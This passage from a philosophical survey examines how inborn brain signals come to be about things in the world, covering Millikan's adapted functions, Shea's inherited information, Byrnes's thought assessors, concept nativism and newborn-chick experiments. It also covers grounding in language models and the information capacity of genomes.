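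Suppose that an octopus now settles on a heap of broken green glass, and its skin shows a pattern that no octopus has ever shown before. Selection has never acted on this pattern, so it has no direct function. But the mechanism's job gives it *derived* functions. One of them is to hide the octopus, which is the job of every pattern the mechanism makes. Another is to match this particular heap of glass. Millikan calls this an *adapted* function, because it depends on the circumstances in which the mechanism is working:

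- The mechanism has the function of producing, for any background *x*, a pattern that matches *x*.
- The background is now *a*.
- So the pattern it produces now has the function of matching *a*.

If the pattern comes out too pale, something has gone wrong, even though no octopus has ever succeeded or failed with that pattern before.

Now suppose that evolution has given human babies a mechanism for learning individual faces, because babies benefited from telling their carers from other people. The mechanism's direct function is to produce, for a person *x* whom the baby keeps meeting, a state that lets the baby keep track of *x*. If a baby keeps meeting her mother, Anna, her brain develops a state that responds to Anna's face, and by the same reasoning that state has the adapted function of keeping track of Anna. Anna played no part in the mechanism's evolution, and her daughter's genes contain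 nothing about her that would help anyone recognise her face. The genes specify only the general function, and the baby's experience determines which person the state has the function of tracking.

The theory also gives a sensible answer when the baby sees Anna's identical twin. If the mechanism was selected for making states that each keep track of one person, the baby's state is about Anna, even though it responds to the twin in just the same way. The baby has therefore mistaken her aunt for her mother, even if she can't tell the twins apart. On a crude causal theory, the state would be about both women.

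Garson has suggested another way for learned states to acquire functions. When the brain keeps some connections and loses others because of what they did, he thinks the ones it keeps have the function of doing what they were kept for, even though connections don't reproduce. But a connection gets this kind of function only after it has been useful, whereas an adapted function is there from the start, so the baby's state can be about Anna, or misrepresent someone else as her, the first time it occurs.

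### Which mother?

Adapted functions inherit any vagueness in the functions they come from, as the gosling that imprinted on a boot shows. If the function of imprinting is to produce a recogniser for *whatever large moving thing the gosling sees first*, then this gosling's recogniser has the function of tracking the boot, and it does this very well. But if the function of imprinting is to produce a recogniser for *the gosling's mother*, something has gone wrong, and it isn't obvious how to describe what.

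The recogniser is still supposed to keep the gosling near its mother, as every such recogniser is. But it is more plausible that learning never properly settled which bird it should track than that it should track the goose that laid the egg. The gosling may have hatched in an incubator and never seen that goose, and it seems strange that a state shaped entirely by a boot should be about her. On this view, the recogniser isn't about any particular bird, so a learned state can have a general function without the specific one that would normally come with it.

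To decide between these descriptions, we have to know whether the inborn mechanism is for large moving things or for mothers, and Neander and Millikan disagree about that. Derived functions explain how the content of an inborn mechanism can become more specific through learning, but they don't settle the dispute over what the inborn content is.

The right description may be different again for a human baby. If evolution favoured learning the face of *whoever looks after you*, then when an adopted baby recognises her adoptive mother, her state is about the right person.

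Ordinary concepts are harder for this theory to explain than faces. Whatever a mechanism for learning faces produces must be about a person. But if the cortex's function is the general one of producing useful concepts, that does little to settle whether a child's new concept is about bicycles or about two-wheeled things, since either might be useful. The narrower a learning mechanism's function, the more definite the functions its products can derive from it. The theory is therefore easier to apply to special-purpose learners, such as the circuits Byrnes calls thought assessors, than to the learned world model as a whole.

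### Information in the genome

The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives inheritance a larger role. He argues that genes carry information about the environment, and that animals use this information as they develop. Where winters are cold, selection makes genes for thick coats more common. Carrying such a gene is therefore evidence that winters will be cold, and the developing animal responds to the gene by growing a thick coat. The gene resembles a signal in Millikan's sense. Development is the consumer, and a cold winter is the condition that explains why responding to the gene was useful.

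Shea's *Inherited Representations Are Read in Development* (2013) argues that this is more than a fanciful way of saying that genes cause thick coats. The argument relies on animals that can use either genes or their surroundings to determine how they develop. In an invented example, an insect can grow long wings, which are best if its pond will dry up, or short ones, which are best if the pond is permanent. The two kinds of pond are equally common. Ninety per cent of the insects in temporary ponds carry a certain gene, compared with 10 per cent in permanent ponds. Temporary ponds are crowded 80 per cent of the time and permanent ones 20 per cent, and within each kind of pond the gene and the crowding are independent.

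For a larva with the gene, the odds that its pond is temporary are 9 to 1. If the pond is also crowded, they rise to

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 36 to 1,

but if it isn't crowded, they fall to

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.25 to 1.

Although the larva doesn't calculate anything, selection could favour a developmental switch that responds to both the gene and the crowding, and uses them in the same way. If crowding gives the larva information about its pond, it is hard to deny that the gene does too. The information from crowding comes from the larva's own surroundings, while the information from the gene comes from the fates of earlier insects.

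Shea uses this idea to analyse the word "innate". It can mean that a trait is present at birth, that the whole species has it, that it is hard to disrupt, that it evolved by natural selection, or that nobody has to learn it. These often go together, but none of them guarantees the others. Shea asks instead where the fit between a trait and its environment comes from. An ostrich hatches with calluses where it will later rest its weight on the ground, before anything has rubbed its skin. A gardener gets calluses from using a spade. Both have thick skin where they need it, but only the ostrich's calluses depend on inherited information about where the rubbing will be.

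This also helps explain why the marks of innateness often occur together. An animal that relies on inherited information needn't wait for its surroundings to supply it, so the trait is likely to appear early and in nearly every member of the species. But a trait can have both of these marks even when the information is learned. Nearly every gosling learns what its mother looks like within a day or so of hatching, yet it gets that information by looking at her.

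A gosling inherits the information that a large moving thing near the nest is worth following, so imprinting is neither simply innate nor simply learned. But it doesn't follow that any signal in the gosling's brain means "mother". The genome might carry information about mothers that helps build a circuit whose signals are only about large moving things. Shea's theory explains how a gosling inherits information about earlier mothers, but we still need Neander's or Millikan's theory to explain what the gosling's own signals are about.

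### Language models

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière apply the idea of selected functions to AI systems that learn almost entirely from text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they distinguish five things people have meant by "grounding", such as having links to the senses or sharing a language with others. They argue that Harnad's problem is about only one of the five, referential grounding, which is the connection between an internal state and the thing in the world it is about.

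In the latest version of their paper, published in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a state is grounded in this sense only if it stands in the right causal and informational relations to the world and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information. They think language models can meet both conditions without cameras or bodies. A model's text comes from people who have dealt with the world, so its internal states can carry information about the world at second hand. Training can then supply the history of selection. In the 2023 version, they emphasized a stage in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model to produce more of what those people prefer. If people prefer true answers, training will tend to preserve states that carry information about the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that the models therefore understand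 anything.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters, but thinks the problem is still unsolved. Taddeo and Floridi's condition would presumably also rule out the proposed solution, since the people who rate the answers already know what the words mean, as Kismet's trainer did.

The proposal also faces a version of the frog's problem. The raters reward answers they believe, and these are usually true, just as small dark moving things are usually food. A state that helped a model earn good ratings might therefore have the function of carrying information about the world, or only about what the raters would accept.

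## The view that inborn signals train the brain to recognise their object

On Steven Byrnes's theory, inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem give the rest of an animal's brain something to learn from, much as people's ratings do for a language model, even if some ratings are wrong. These circuits can't recognise a mother or an insult, but they respond to crude signs of things that matter, and the parts of the brain that learn can discover what else goes with those signs.

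In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes rejects two easy answers to how Rita's insult sets off an inborn reaction. One is that the genome wires the reaction to the right neurons, which Turner argued against in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. The other is that the brain simply learns the connection. It may, but this kind of learning works by correcting errors, so something has to determine what the right output would have been. If that something already had to recognise insults, we would still need to explain how it does so.

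### How a thought assessor learns

In Byrnes's answer, a detector in the brainstem responds to a simple sensory pattern. When the detector fires, it sets off an inborn reaction and sends a teaching signal, which gives a learning circuit the output it should have produced. The circuit, which Byrnes calls a thought assessor, takes its input from the learned world model and adjusts its connections until it can predict the teaching signal. Its output goes back to the hypothalamus or brainstem.

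This arrangement avoids the problem of locating a concept. The genome can't specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will come to represent spiders, but it can specify an assessor, a detector connected to it and a fixed destination for the assessor's output. The output goes there whatever the assessor learns, so the genome can also specify a suitable reaction at that destination.

Suppose the detector responds to small things that skitter. It will fire at a centipede but miss a venomous spider sitting still. After a few encounters, though, the assessor may also respond to the look of a resting spider and to the word "spider". If someone tells you there is a spider behind you, you feel uneasy, although no inborn detector could respond to the meaning of the sentence. The assessor's output alone sets off the reaction, which Byrnes calls "defer-to-predictor mode".

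Asterisk's essay on the theory says that there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, each predicting a different inborn response, such as goosebumps, crying or running from a predator. It also describes a precedent, a computational model that Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed in 2012 of how infants learn to recognise hands. In the model, an inborn detector responds when one thing makes another move, and the system labels the likely source of the movement as a hand. Once the system can recognise hands, it can use them to learn a harder task, telling where people are looking, by assuming that eyes tend to look towards hands.

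### A worked example

Suppose an assessor in a gosling's brain receives two learned features, the mother's outline and her call. Each feature x is 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't, and the assessor's output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where the weights w₁ and w₂ start at zero. Whenever the detector fires, the target output is 1, and each weight changes by

0.25 × (target − y) × x.

Byrnes says only that the difference between target and output drives the learning, so the exact rule and the numbers are for illustration. If both features are active each time the detector fires, the first three exposures go like this:

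| Exposure | Output before | Error | Each weight after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.875 |

Now the mother stands still and calls. The detector needs movement, so it doesn't respond, but both features are active and the assessor's output is 0.875. If she stands still without calling, the output is 0.4375. The assessor can now pick out the mother in conditions where the detector that trained it can't.

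If a box with its own outline and a scraping noise had moved past the gosling instead, the numbers would have been the same, and the gosling would have learned to recognise boxes just as well.

The assessor could also learn about things that were there by accident. Suppose a grassy bank is in view during all three exposures, as a third active feature. The output then reaches 0.98, and the bank, the outline and the call each have a weight of about 0.33. The bank loses this weight only if the gosling sees it on its own while the detector is silent, and the silence counts as a target of 0. Each such occasion reduces the bank's weight by a quarter.

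But if the detector's silence counts as a target of 0, the assessor's response to the mother will also fall when she is motionless. In the original example, a single look at her standing still and calling would cut the response from 0.875 to 0.4375. With a lower learning rate and many exposures, the response to her would settle near the fraction of the time that the detector fires when she is around. It could be 0.6 for a mother who moves 60 per cent of the time, and close to zero for the bank. The assessor would still distinguish them, but it would have learned how often the detector fires when the mother is around rather than whether she is there.

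The only training Byrnes mentions in his sketch of imprinting happens when the detector fires. This keeps the gosling from unlearning its mother when she is motionless, but something else then has to stop it from getting attached to the scenery. His later work relies on attention for much of this.

### Three sketches

In the sketch of imprinting, the assessor stops learning when the critical period ends, and from then on its output rewards the gosling for planning how to reach the imprinted object as well as for being near it. A reader of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* objected that if the world model keeps changing after that, the neurons that once represented the mother may come to represent something else. Byrnes wasn't sure that this happens. If it does, he suggested, the brain could perhaps retrain the assessor whenever its output was above 95 per cent, but without an independent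 check, the assessor might end up responding to patterns in noise. He also suggested that the circuit might shut down as the goose grows up, leaving some other mechanism to keep it with familiar geese. In a later exchange, he pointed out that adults can still understand memories from decades ago, which suggests that representations stay fairly stable after early childhood. Byrnes says in *Excerpts from my neuroscience to do list* (2025) that he mostly hasn't looked into the literature on imprinting.

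His second sketch is about young children's fear of strangers. Inborn detectors respond to the sight, sound and smell of an adult, and by default their signals frighten the child. But the circuit that produces the fear also receives the assessors' output, and it doesn't produce fear if they predict safety and comfort.

The first time a child meets a certain man, the assessors predict nothing in particular, so she is frightened. The teaching signal then trains them to predict fear when he appears. She is frightened again at their second meeting, but this time he stays for an hour and brings out a toy, and nothing bad happens. Her fear fades, and the assessors learn to predict play instead. When he next visits, she is pleased to see him.

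This circuit detects adults, and a stranger is just an adult whom the child hasn't yet learned to associate with comfort. The genome can therefore make children react to strangers, who have no appearance in common, without building a detector for strangers.

Children may not need a special circuit, though. Another reader suggested that they learn early on that people are much harder to predict than objects, and are wary of people until they learn which ones are friendly. A parent reported that his son was happy to be handled by anyone until he was about four months old, although he seemed to recognise his parents long before that. If this is typical, Byrnes's circuit would have to start working some months after birth. Byrnes offered the sketch as practice in thinking about such mechanisms, and doesn't feel strongly that it describes real children.

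The third sketch matters most for Rita's insult because it concerns reactions to other people's feelings. Suppose one of your assessors has learned to predict a cringe when someone is about to punch you in the stomach. You then see someone punch somebody else in the stomach. Your world model represents this differently from a punch to you, but the two representations share parts, such as the ideas of a punch and a stomach. The assessor therefore sends a weaker version of the same signal. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation".

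He distinguishes transient simulation, which is over in a fraction of a second, from empathy in the usual sense, which lasts longer and often takes effort. Transient simulation needn't make you kind. If you learn that your rival is suffering, the same sort of signal might cause pleasure.

An obvious problem with the sketch is that once you have watched enough punches land on other people without being hurt yourself, the assessor should learn not to respond to them. Byrnes thought the brain could prevent this by withholding the error signal during such simulations, but it would need some way to tell when one was happening.

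### The account of May 2026

The current version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, from May 2026, tries to supply what was missing by using interoception, the sense of what is happening in your own body, which here includes pain. The world model learns concepts for these feelings, as it does for things you see. Your current bodily state determines which of these concepts are active while you attend to your body, but other thoughts can activate them when you attend to something else.

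Suppose that you see your colleague Zoe looking tense. According to Byrnes, something like this happens:

1. Inborn detectors for other people, which respond to such things as faces and voices, set off what he calls the social attention reflex.
2. The reflex turns your attention towards Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from your own body. Your concepts of feelings are now free to take on whatever fits your thoughts about her, so the concept of tension becomes active.
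3. An assessor that has learned to recognise that concept responds to it. This assessor learns only while you attend to your own feelings, so seeing tension in others can't train it to stop responding.
4. A gate that opens only during the reflex lets the assessor's signal through. It reaches a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that deals with how other people feel.

The world model learns to infer a feeling from a face by ordinary learning. You notice that you tend to smile when you are pleased, so you come to associate smiles with pleasure. When someone else smiles, the association works in the opposite direction, from the smile to the concept of pleasure.

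Byrnes then proposes an inborn circuit that uses these signals to produce both compassion and spite. A rough formula for its effect is

reaction = a × f × p.

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, with negative values for displeasure, f is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and a is how strongly the encounter arouses you. A friend's pain makes p negative and f positive, so the result is unpleasant. An enemy's pain makes both negative, so the result is pleasant. (Byrnes doesn't think that arousal works only by multiplication, since very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.)

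He argues that the same circuit makes us want people to like us. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or speaks to us, and that person is usually thinking about us then. The circuit therefore mostly ends up rewarding us when other people are pleased with us.

On this theory, Rita's voice and gaze set off the reflex. Byrnes's knowledge of grammar, politics and Rita leads his world model to represent her as looking down on him, which activates a concept of displeasure. An assessor signals the displeasure while the gate is open, so the circuit produces the sting. No inborn part of his brain has to represent politics or even an insult. If the brain works this way, the theory seems to answer his version of the grounding problem.

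One consequence is that social instincts can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think. The hypothalamus has inborn signals for pain, body temperature and goosebumps, but not for saxophones, so it can't use the information if you imagine that Zoe is looking at one.

### How much of this is evidence

The evidence is strongest for the first parts of the theory. Nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently from other things when they mate, fight or look after their young, so they must have some inborn way to detect them. Asterisk's essay cites research that identified circuits for loneliness and mating in the mouse hypothalamus. It also reports that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that signal to different compartments of a learning centre. This is roughly what we would expect if brains trained many assessors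 separately, although a fly's compartments needn't work like a human amygdala.

The social attention reflex and the gate are conjectures. Byrnes guesses that the reflex is somewhere in the hypothalamus, and in April 2026 he withdrew a suggestion about which part was more likely. He lists several possible locations for the assessors that read concepts of feelings, including the insula and parts of the prefrontal cortex, and says he doesn't know which is right. He proposes that researchers find the brainstem's face detector, trace where it sends signals and study those places one at a time.

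Byrnes calls the detectors and assessors "rock-solid" in his mind and feels "pretty good" about the part on reading other people's feelings, but describes the specific social circuits as much more speculative and oversimplified at best. He revised the middle of the account in May 2026, partly to remove errors. He used to think that we want admiration from people we admire, but now thinks that we want it from people with whom our interactions feel important.

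Byrnes's behavioural evidence also fits simpler theories. For instance, rats free trapped companions if they feel friendly towards them, but he points out that rats may just squeak in a certain way when happy, and that other rats may find the sound rewarding.

Similarly, an inborn detector for scowls or angry voices could train an ordinary assessor to predict other people's displeasure, even when they are being polite. This would need no gate or simulation. When a reader suggested that we might have inborn responses to facial expressions, Byrnes replied that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. His reply counts against an account that relies on faces alone, but not against one that also includes voices.

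He has also argued for transient simulations by elimination, saying that he can't think of any other way to build most social instincts if his general picture of the brain is right. On that picture, the cortex starts without useful knowledge, so the argument won't persuade anyone who believes in inborn concepts.

### Picking out a concept by examples

Leo Gao's objection to Turner is a more ambitious version of the idea behind thought assessors. Gao argued that a few examples or constraints could pick out a concept without specifying where it is in the brain or exactly what it covers. For example, to connect a circuit to the neuron that comes to represent trees, the genome could encode ten pictures of trees and specify a search, once the brain has developed, for the neuron that responds most strongly to them. Gao meant this as an illustration and didn't think that the genome contains actual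 pictures.

The constraints that pick out death might be that it follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves its victims powerless. People from different cultures disagree about what happens after death, but they agree that a dead lion can't kill you. So someone who believes in ghosts and someone who doesn't would both have a concept that satisfied these constraints.

Turner accepted that this was possible in theory, but he compared it to proposals for making AI safe that nobody can immediately refute and that usually fail when someone tries them. He also thought many of the concepts in Gao's constraints were as hard for the genome to access as the concept of death. Another participant said that if the fear of death were inborn, children should fear death as soon as they understood what it was, but adults often have to explain to them that it is bad. Gao conceded that the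 fear of death could come from other fears, and said he expected genes to hardwire only a few things.

Turner's point about the constraints seems decisive for the concept of death. A constraint is useful only if a mechanism built by the genome can check it. Such a mechanism could check which neurons respond to a picture, because signals from the eyes enter the brain at a predictable place. But it can't check which concept "follows serious illness" unless it is already connected to the concept of illness.

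Someone else in the discussion suggested, more modestly, that the genome could build a face detector and store the face a baby sees most often, or the faces of people who smell like amniotic fluid. The reply was that genes could do this, but it probably wouldn't locate the learned concept of family.

Byrnes's theory needs only the modest version, because his detectors find examples in the animal's surroundings and the genome doesn't have to store any. This works well for spiders and mothers, which have a typical look or smell. It doesn't explain how a fear of death could be inborn, since no sight or smell reliably goes with the thought of dying.

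### Binding through the body

Turner's other critic thought that the idea of an armed stranger is connected to bodily fear from the start, because the cortex learns partly by predicting the state of the body. If so, an assessor would not need to make that connection.

Byrnes agrees that the world model learns to predict bodily arousal. In a note to an earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he asked why the brain would also need an assessor to predict the same thing. He answered that the cortex makes its predictions in a code that differs from one brain to another. It may contain neurons that are active just before the heart races, but a circuit in the hypothalamus can't use them if the genome doesn't specify which neurons they are. An assessor turns their activity into a signal on a genetically specified line.

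If Byrnes is right, the critic has described half of the mechanism. Learning to predict the body explains why the idea of an armed stranger includes fear, but not how the idea alone can make your heart race, which was the critic's own example.

### What the trained assessor is about

Suppose the gosling's assessor learned from its real mother. Later, when the mother stands still and calls, the assessor responds but the detector doesn't. When a cow walks past, the detector responds but the assessor doesn't. The assessor is wrong both times if it is about the cue, a large moving thing, but right both times if it is about the mother.

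The way the assessor learned suggests that it is about the cue. If learning keeps whichever connections help to predict the detector, then predicting the detector is plausibly their function. But the gosling's use of the output suggests that the assessor is about the mother, at least on Millikan's theory, because following whatever the assessor picked out helped earlier goslings when it was their mother. After the critical period, nothing corrects the assessor to match the detector, and its output serves only to guide the gosling. It then seems more natural to say that the assessor is about the mother.

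A third possibility is that the assessor is about whatever was present during training. Someone asked Byrnes why, if you are alone in a dark basement and a spider lands on an old exercise bike, you don't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes first replied that your attention would be on the spider, but later accepted that you do learn something about the bike. The assessor treats that bike, the basement and the dim light as weak evidence of danger. If spiders jumped out of five exercise bikes in five different places, you would notice the fear, and it would fade if you then saw plenty of harmless bikes.

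This is a sensible answer, and it shows why the assessor doesn't have to be about everything that was present. Something can be evidence for a conclusion without being part of it, as smoke is evidence of fire. But Byrnes sometimes says the bike is evidence of danger and sometimes of physiological arousal, meaning the body's own state of alarm. The difference hardly matters for his purposes, but it matters a great deal to what the assessor is about.

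If the assessor's signal means that arousal is coming, it can make itself true, because in defer-to-predictor mode the signal can itself cause arousal. Suppose you mistook a coil of rope for a snake and your heart raced. The signal would have been correct. On this reading it could almost never be wrong, which was also the problem with the crude causal theory. If the signal means danger instead, then it was a false alarm when you saw the rope, as most people would say.

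The original detector may also be better described as being about danger than about spiders. Byrnes notes that any such detector will respond to some odd patterns that have nothing to do with spiders. If one of those patterns accompanied another threat, recoiling from it would also have helped our ancestors, and this would be part of why selection shaped the detector as it did. On Neander's theory, the detector is only about a certain look and movement, not about spiders or danger.

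The assessors in the account of May 2026 raise a further problem because they learn from your own feelings and then respond to other people's. The same signal from an assessor's neurons seems to mean that you are tense when the gate is closed and that Zoe is tense when it is open. A theory based only on how the assessor learned would imply that it is wrong about you whenever it is right about Zoe. Millikan can say that the signal has two consumers, one of which evolved because it helped our ancestors respond to how other people felt.

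## The view that some concepts are inborn

Byrnes needs thought assessors because he assumes that the cortex starts out without useful concepts. If babies had a concept of a person at birth, the genome might be able to connect a reaction directly to that concept. Many psychologists and philosophers think that some concepts are inborn, which would narrow the gap between inborn signals and the world model. But they disagree about which ones, and even about what "inborn" means.

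### Fodor and the doorknob

Fodor, who raised the disjunction problem, held the most extreme view, which Laurence and Margolis (2024) call radical concept nativism in *The Building Blocks of Thought*. On this view, essentially all lexical concepts are innate. A lexical concept is a concept that a single word expresses, so the view covers "bicycle" as well as "mother".

His argument goes roughly like this:

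1. To learn a concept, you form a hypothesis about what it applies to and test the hypothesis against examples.
2. You can't form the hypothesis that a new word applies to green things unless you can already think about green things.
3. So learning can only combine concepts you already have.
4. Most lexical concepts aren't combinations of simpler ones.
5. So people don't learn most lexical concepts.

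The fourth step is more plausible than it sounds. A horse painted with stripes satisfies Harnad's formula for "zebra" but is not a zebra, and attempts to define other ordinary words have similar problems.

Fodor used "innate" to mean that experience triggers these concepts without providing evidence for them, much as lengthening days bring a bird into breeding condition without teaching it about breeding. In principle, anything could be a trigger, yet people usually get the concept of a doorknob from seeing doorknobs, as they would if they learned it. Fodor recognised this problem and later made the much weaker suggestion that we may inherit only a tendency to acquire the concept from typical examples.

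The first step of the argument is the most doubtful. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the Building Blocks Model*, hold that people can learn new basic concepts in several ways. Suppose a child sees an unfamiliar animal, sets up a new mental label for it, stores its appearance under the label and assumes that the label also applies to other animals of the same kind. She now has a new concept without having formulated a hypothesis that already contained it. Like Millikan's octopus, she has an inborn mechanism for making new things.

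### Carey's core cognition

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey defended a more moderate view in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), that babies have a few inborn systems for representing objects, agents and number. She called these systems core cognition. Each has analysers that use perceptual information to pick out, for example, the objects in a scene. For Carey, a representation is innate if these analysers aren't learned.

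Her best argument is that young babies represent things they aren't currently sensing. In an experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds watched a hand put a doll on a small stage. A screen came up to hide it, and the hand added a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the babies looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. They seemed to expect two objects, though they had never seen two together on the stage. This expectation is hard to describe as a response to colours and edges.

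Mascalzoni, Regolin and Vallortigara report in *Innate sensitivity for self-propelled causal agency in newly hatched chicks* that chicks with no visual experience prefer to stay near an object that moves by itself rather than one that moves because something has hit it.

Carey thought that some number concepts are learned. She argued that babies can keep track of up to about three objects exactly and of larger numbers only roughly. A child then learns "one, two, three, four, five" as a rhyme, works out what the first few words mean, and eventually notices that each word in the list stands for one more than the word before. This gives the child the concept of seven, which neither inborn system could represent. Carey called this process bootstrapping. Margolis and Laurence agree that it produces new basic concepts, but think it is several processes rather than one.

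### Laurence and Margolis's broader case

Laurence and Margolis argue that many concepts, in many domains, are either innate or come from what they call rationalist learning mechanisms, which are specialised for learning about one kind of thing. The indigo bunting, a bird that migrates at night, has such a mechanism. It finds north by learning which point in the sky the stars turn around. The ornithologist Stephen Emlen raised young buntings under a planetarium sky that turned around the star Betelgeuse, and in the autumn they tried to fly as if Betelgeuse marked north. The birds had learned where north was, but with a mechanism that is useless for learning anything else.

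*The Building Blocks of Thought* defines the innate part of the mind as the set of psychological traits that we don't learn and that make all our learning possible. The book offers seven arguments that this set contains a great deal of specialised equipment. It presents them together as an inference to the best explanation, so no single argument has to settle the matter.

In *Concepts, core knowledge, and the rationalism–empiricism debate*, Margolis and Laurence (2024) emphasise the poverty of the stimulus. A child's experience is compatible with many generalisations, yet children mostly settle on the same ones. A child who hears "rabbit" as a rabbit runs past takes the word to mean the animal, not its ears or its running. Something must favour that interpretation before she has any evidence for it. Margolis and Laurence conclude that we should accept more inborn structure than the six core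 systems the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposes. But the argument shows only that children have biases, and a general bias towards whole objects would be enough to explain the "rabbit" case.

Carruthers says in *Innateness in Mind* that current nativism is mostly about specialised learning mechanisms with inborn structure and content. If so, nativists and empiricists disagree less than their slogans imply. Byrnes, for instance, is an empiricist about the cortex, but he also proposes inborn detectors and thought assessors, which arguably makes him something of a nativist about the whole brain.

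### Chicks and hidden objects

The review *Origins of Knowledge* points out that evidence from babies a few months old fits both inborn abilities and very early learning. Wynn's babies, for example, had been looking at things for five months. Researchers can't raise a baby without letting it see objects, but they can control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. Chicks can also walk to what they are looking for.

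Chiandetti and Vallortigara (2011), in *Intuitive physical reasoning about occluded objects by inexperienced chicks*, raised each chick alone with a small object, on which it imprinted. The object would move behind one of two identical screens, and the chick got used to rejoining it there. In the test, the object disappeared and the chick then faced two screens that differed in slant, height or width. Chicks consistently went to the screen that could have been hiding the object, even if they had never been able to touch or peck at the object.

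These chicks had already seen the object go behind screens, so they might have learned from that. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) removed this possibility in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*. They hatched 16 chicks in darkness and wore night-vision goggles to carry them to chambers with a monitor at each end. The food was a heap of grain in a transparent trough, because a heap doesn't keep its shape as an object does. For four days, eight of the chicks saw only a red three-lobed object moving around a virtual room, and nothing ever hid it.

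From the fifth day, whenever a chick approached its object, two virtual screens rose from the floor. In the easier trials, the object moved behind one of them. In the harder trials, one screen slid to the middle, covered the object and slid back with the object behind it. The object then stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera tracked the chick. During the first minute, all eight chicks spent significantly more time by the correct screen in the easier trials, and seven did in the harder ones. By the second minute, the preference was weak. The experimenters collected more than 700 trials from each chick, so the results don't depend on a few lucky choices.

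The other eight chicks saw thousands of hidings in their first four days. For four chicks, the object always reappeared from behind the screen it had gone behind, and for the other four, it always came from behind the opposite screen. Both patterns were equally predictable, so a chick that learned from experience should have adapted to either. But in the test all eight chicks waited by the screen that the object had gone behind, which means four of them were acting on an expectation that their experience had always contradicted.

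This result may not show that chicks have a *concept* of an object. A chick could pass the easier test by going to the place where it last saw the object, without representing the object as still existing. The harder test rules out that strategy, because the chick last saw the object in the middle of the room. However, the chicks from the unnatural world, which provide the best evidence that the expectation resists experience, took only the easier test.

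Other results suggest limits to what chicks understand. According to the review *Thinking chickens*, chicks have trouble using the direction a ball they have imprinted on was moving to predict where it will stop out of sight. Wood and colleagues mention that chicks do worse at finding hidden objects if they grow up with an object that makes *visible* jumps. So even if the expectation is inborn, some kinds of experience can damage it.

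### Lessons before birth

Wood and colleagues suggest that chicks acquire their expectation that objects move continuously inside the egg. Long before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retinas. Each wave is a bounded patch that moves along a connected path, so it affects the rest of the visual system much as a moving object would. A connection between two brain cells also tends to strengthen when one fires just before the other, which favours patterns that change smoothly. An animal with both features could learn that things move continuously before it had seen anything. If a critical period then ended, later experience might not be able to change what the animal had learned.

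The computer scientists James Bednar and Risto Miikkulainen had used a similar idea in 2003 to model newborns' preference for faces. They assumed that before birth the brain generates patterns of three dots, arranged like two eyes and a mouth. They trained a simulated visual cortex on these patterns, and it then responded to faces more than to most other images. They had not put a picture of a face into the model or specified which of its cells would respond to one. If real brains work this way, the genome can produce a category without storing it, by specifying only a source of simple patterns and a cortex that learns from them.

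This also suggests a way round Turner's argument. Suppose the source of the dots also sent a teaching signal to a thought assessor. The assessor could then learn which cortical cells had come to respond to face-like patterns, and a baby's inborn reaction would already be connected to a cortical category at birth. This would be Gao's proposal with the examples produced inside the brain. None of the work described here shows that brains do this, and it wouldn't work for death or insults, which no pattern of dots resembles.

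Such a category counts as innate by Shea's standard, because the fit between the cortex and real faces comes from inherited information and not from looking at faces. It may not count as innate on Carey's definition, because the cortex got its face analyser by adjusting its connections in response to patterns of activity, which looks very much like learning.

### How much a genome can specify

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that genomes are far too small to list the connections in a large brain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, give the figures. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. A table with one entry for every pair would take

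302² ≈ 90,000 bits,

and the worm's genome could hold about 200 million. For people the comparison comes out the other way. The human cortex has about 10¹⁰ neurons, and a list of their connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, while the genome holds only about 10⁹. The list wouldn't fit even if the genome were several hundred thousand times larger.

So the genome must contain rules for wiring, and rules can be very compact. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues wanted to know whether compact rules could also produce a network with a specific skill. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits, with about 600,000 connections, and a much smaller network of about 2,000 parameters to serve as its genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one produced the strength of the connection between them.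 The researchers trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting connections, rebuilt the large network from the small one's output, and repeated the process. Their aim, in effect, was to minimise

J = E₀ + γH,

where E₀ is the error of the newly built network before it has any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and γ determines how much a larger genome counts against a solution.

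The newly built network got 94 per cent of digits right. Guessing would have scored 10 per cent, and an ordinary network reached about 98 per cent after full training. When the genome was more than 1,000 times smaller than the network it built, the network still scored 79 per cent. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) likewise concludes from other tasks that a strict limit of this kind need not impair performance.

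If each of the 2,000 parameters took 32 bits, the rules for reading digits would take up 64,000 bits, less than a ten-thousandth of the human genome. Real development is very different from this model, but the calculation suggests that the genome has room for quite a few inborn categories. Fodor's view is harder to fit within that limit. At 64,000 bits each, concepts for 50,000 words would take 3.2 billion bits, more than the whole genome, unless they shared most of their wiring rules.

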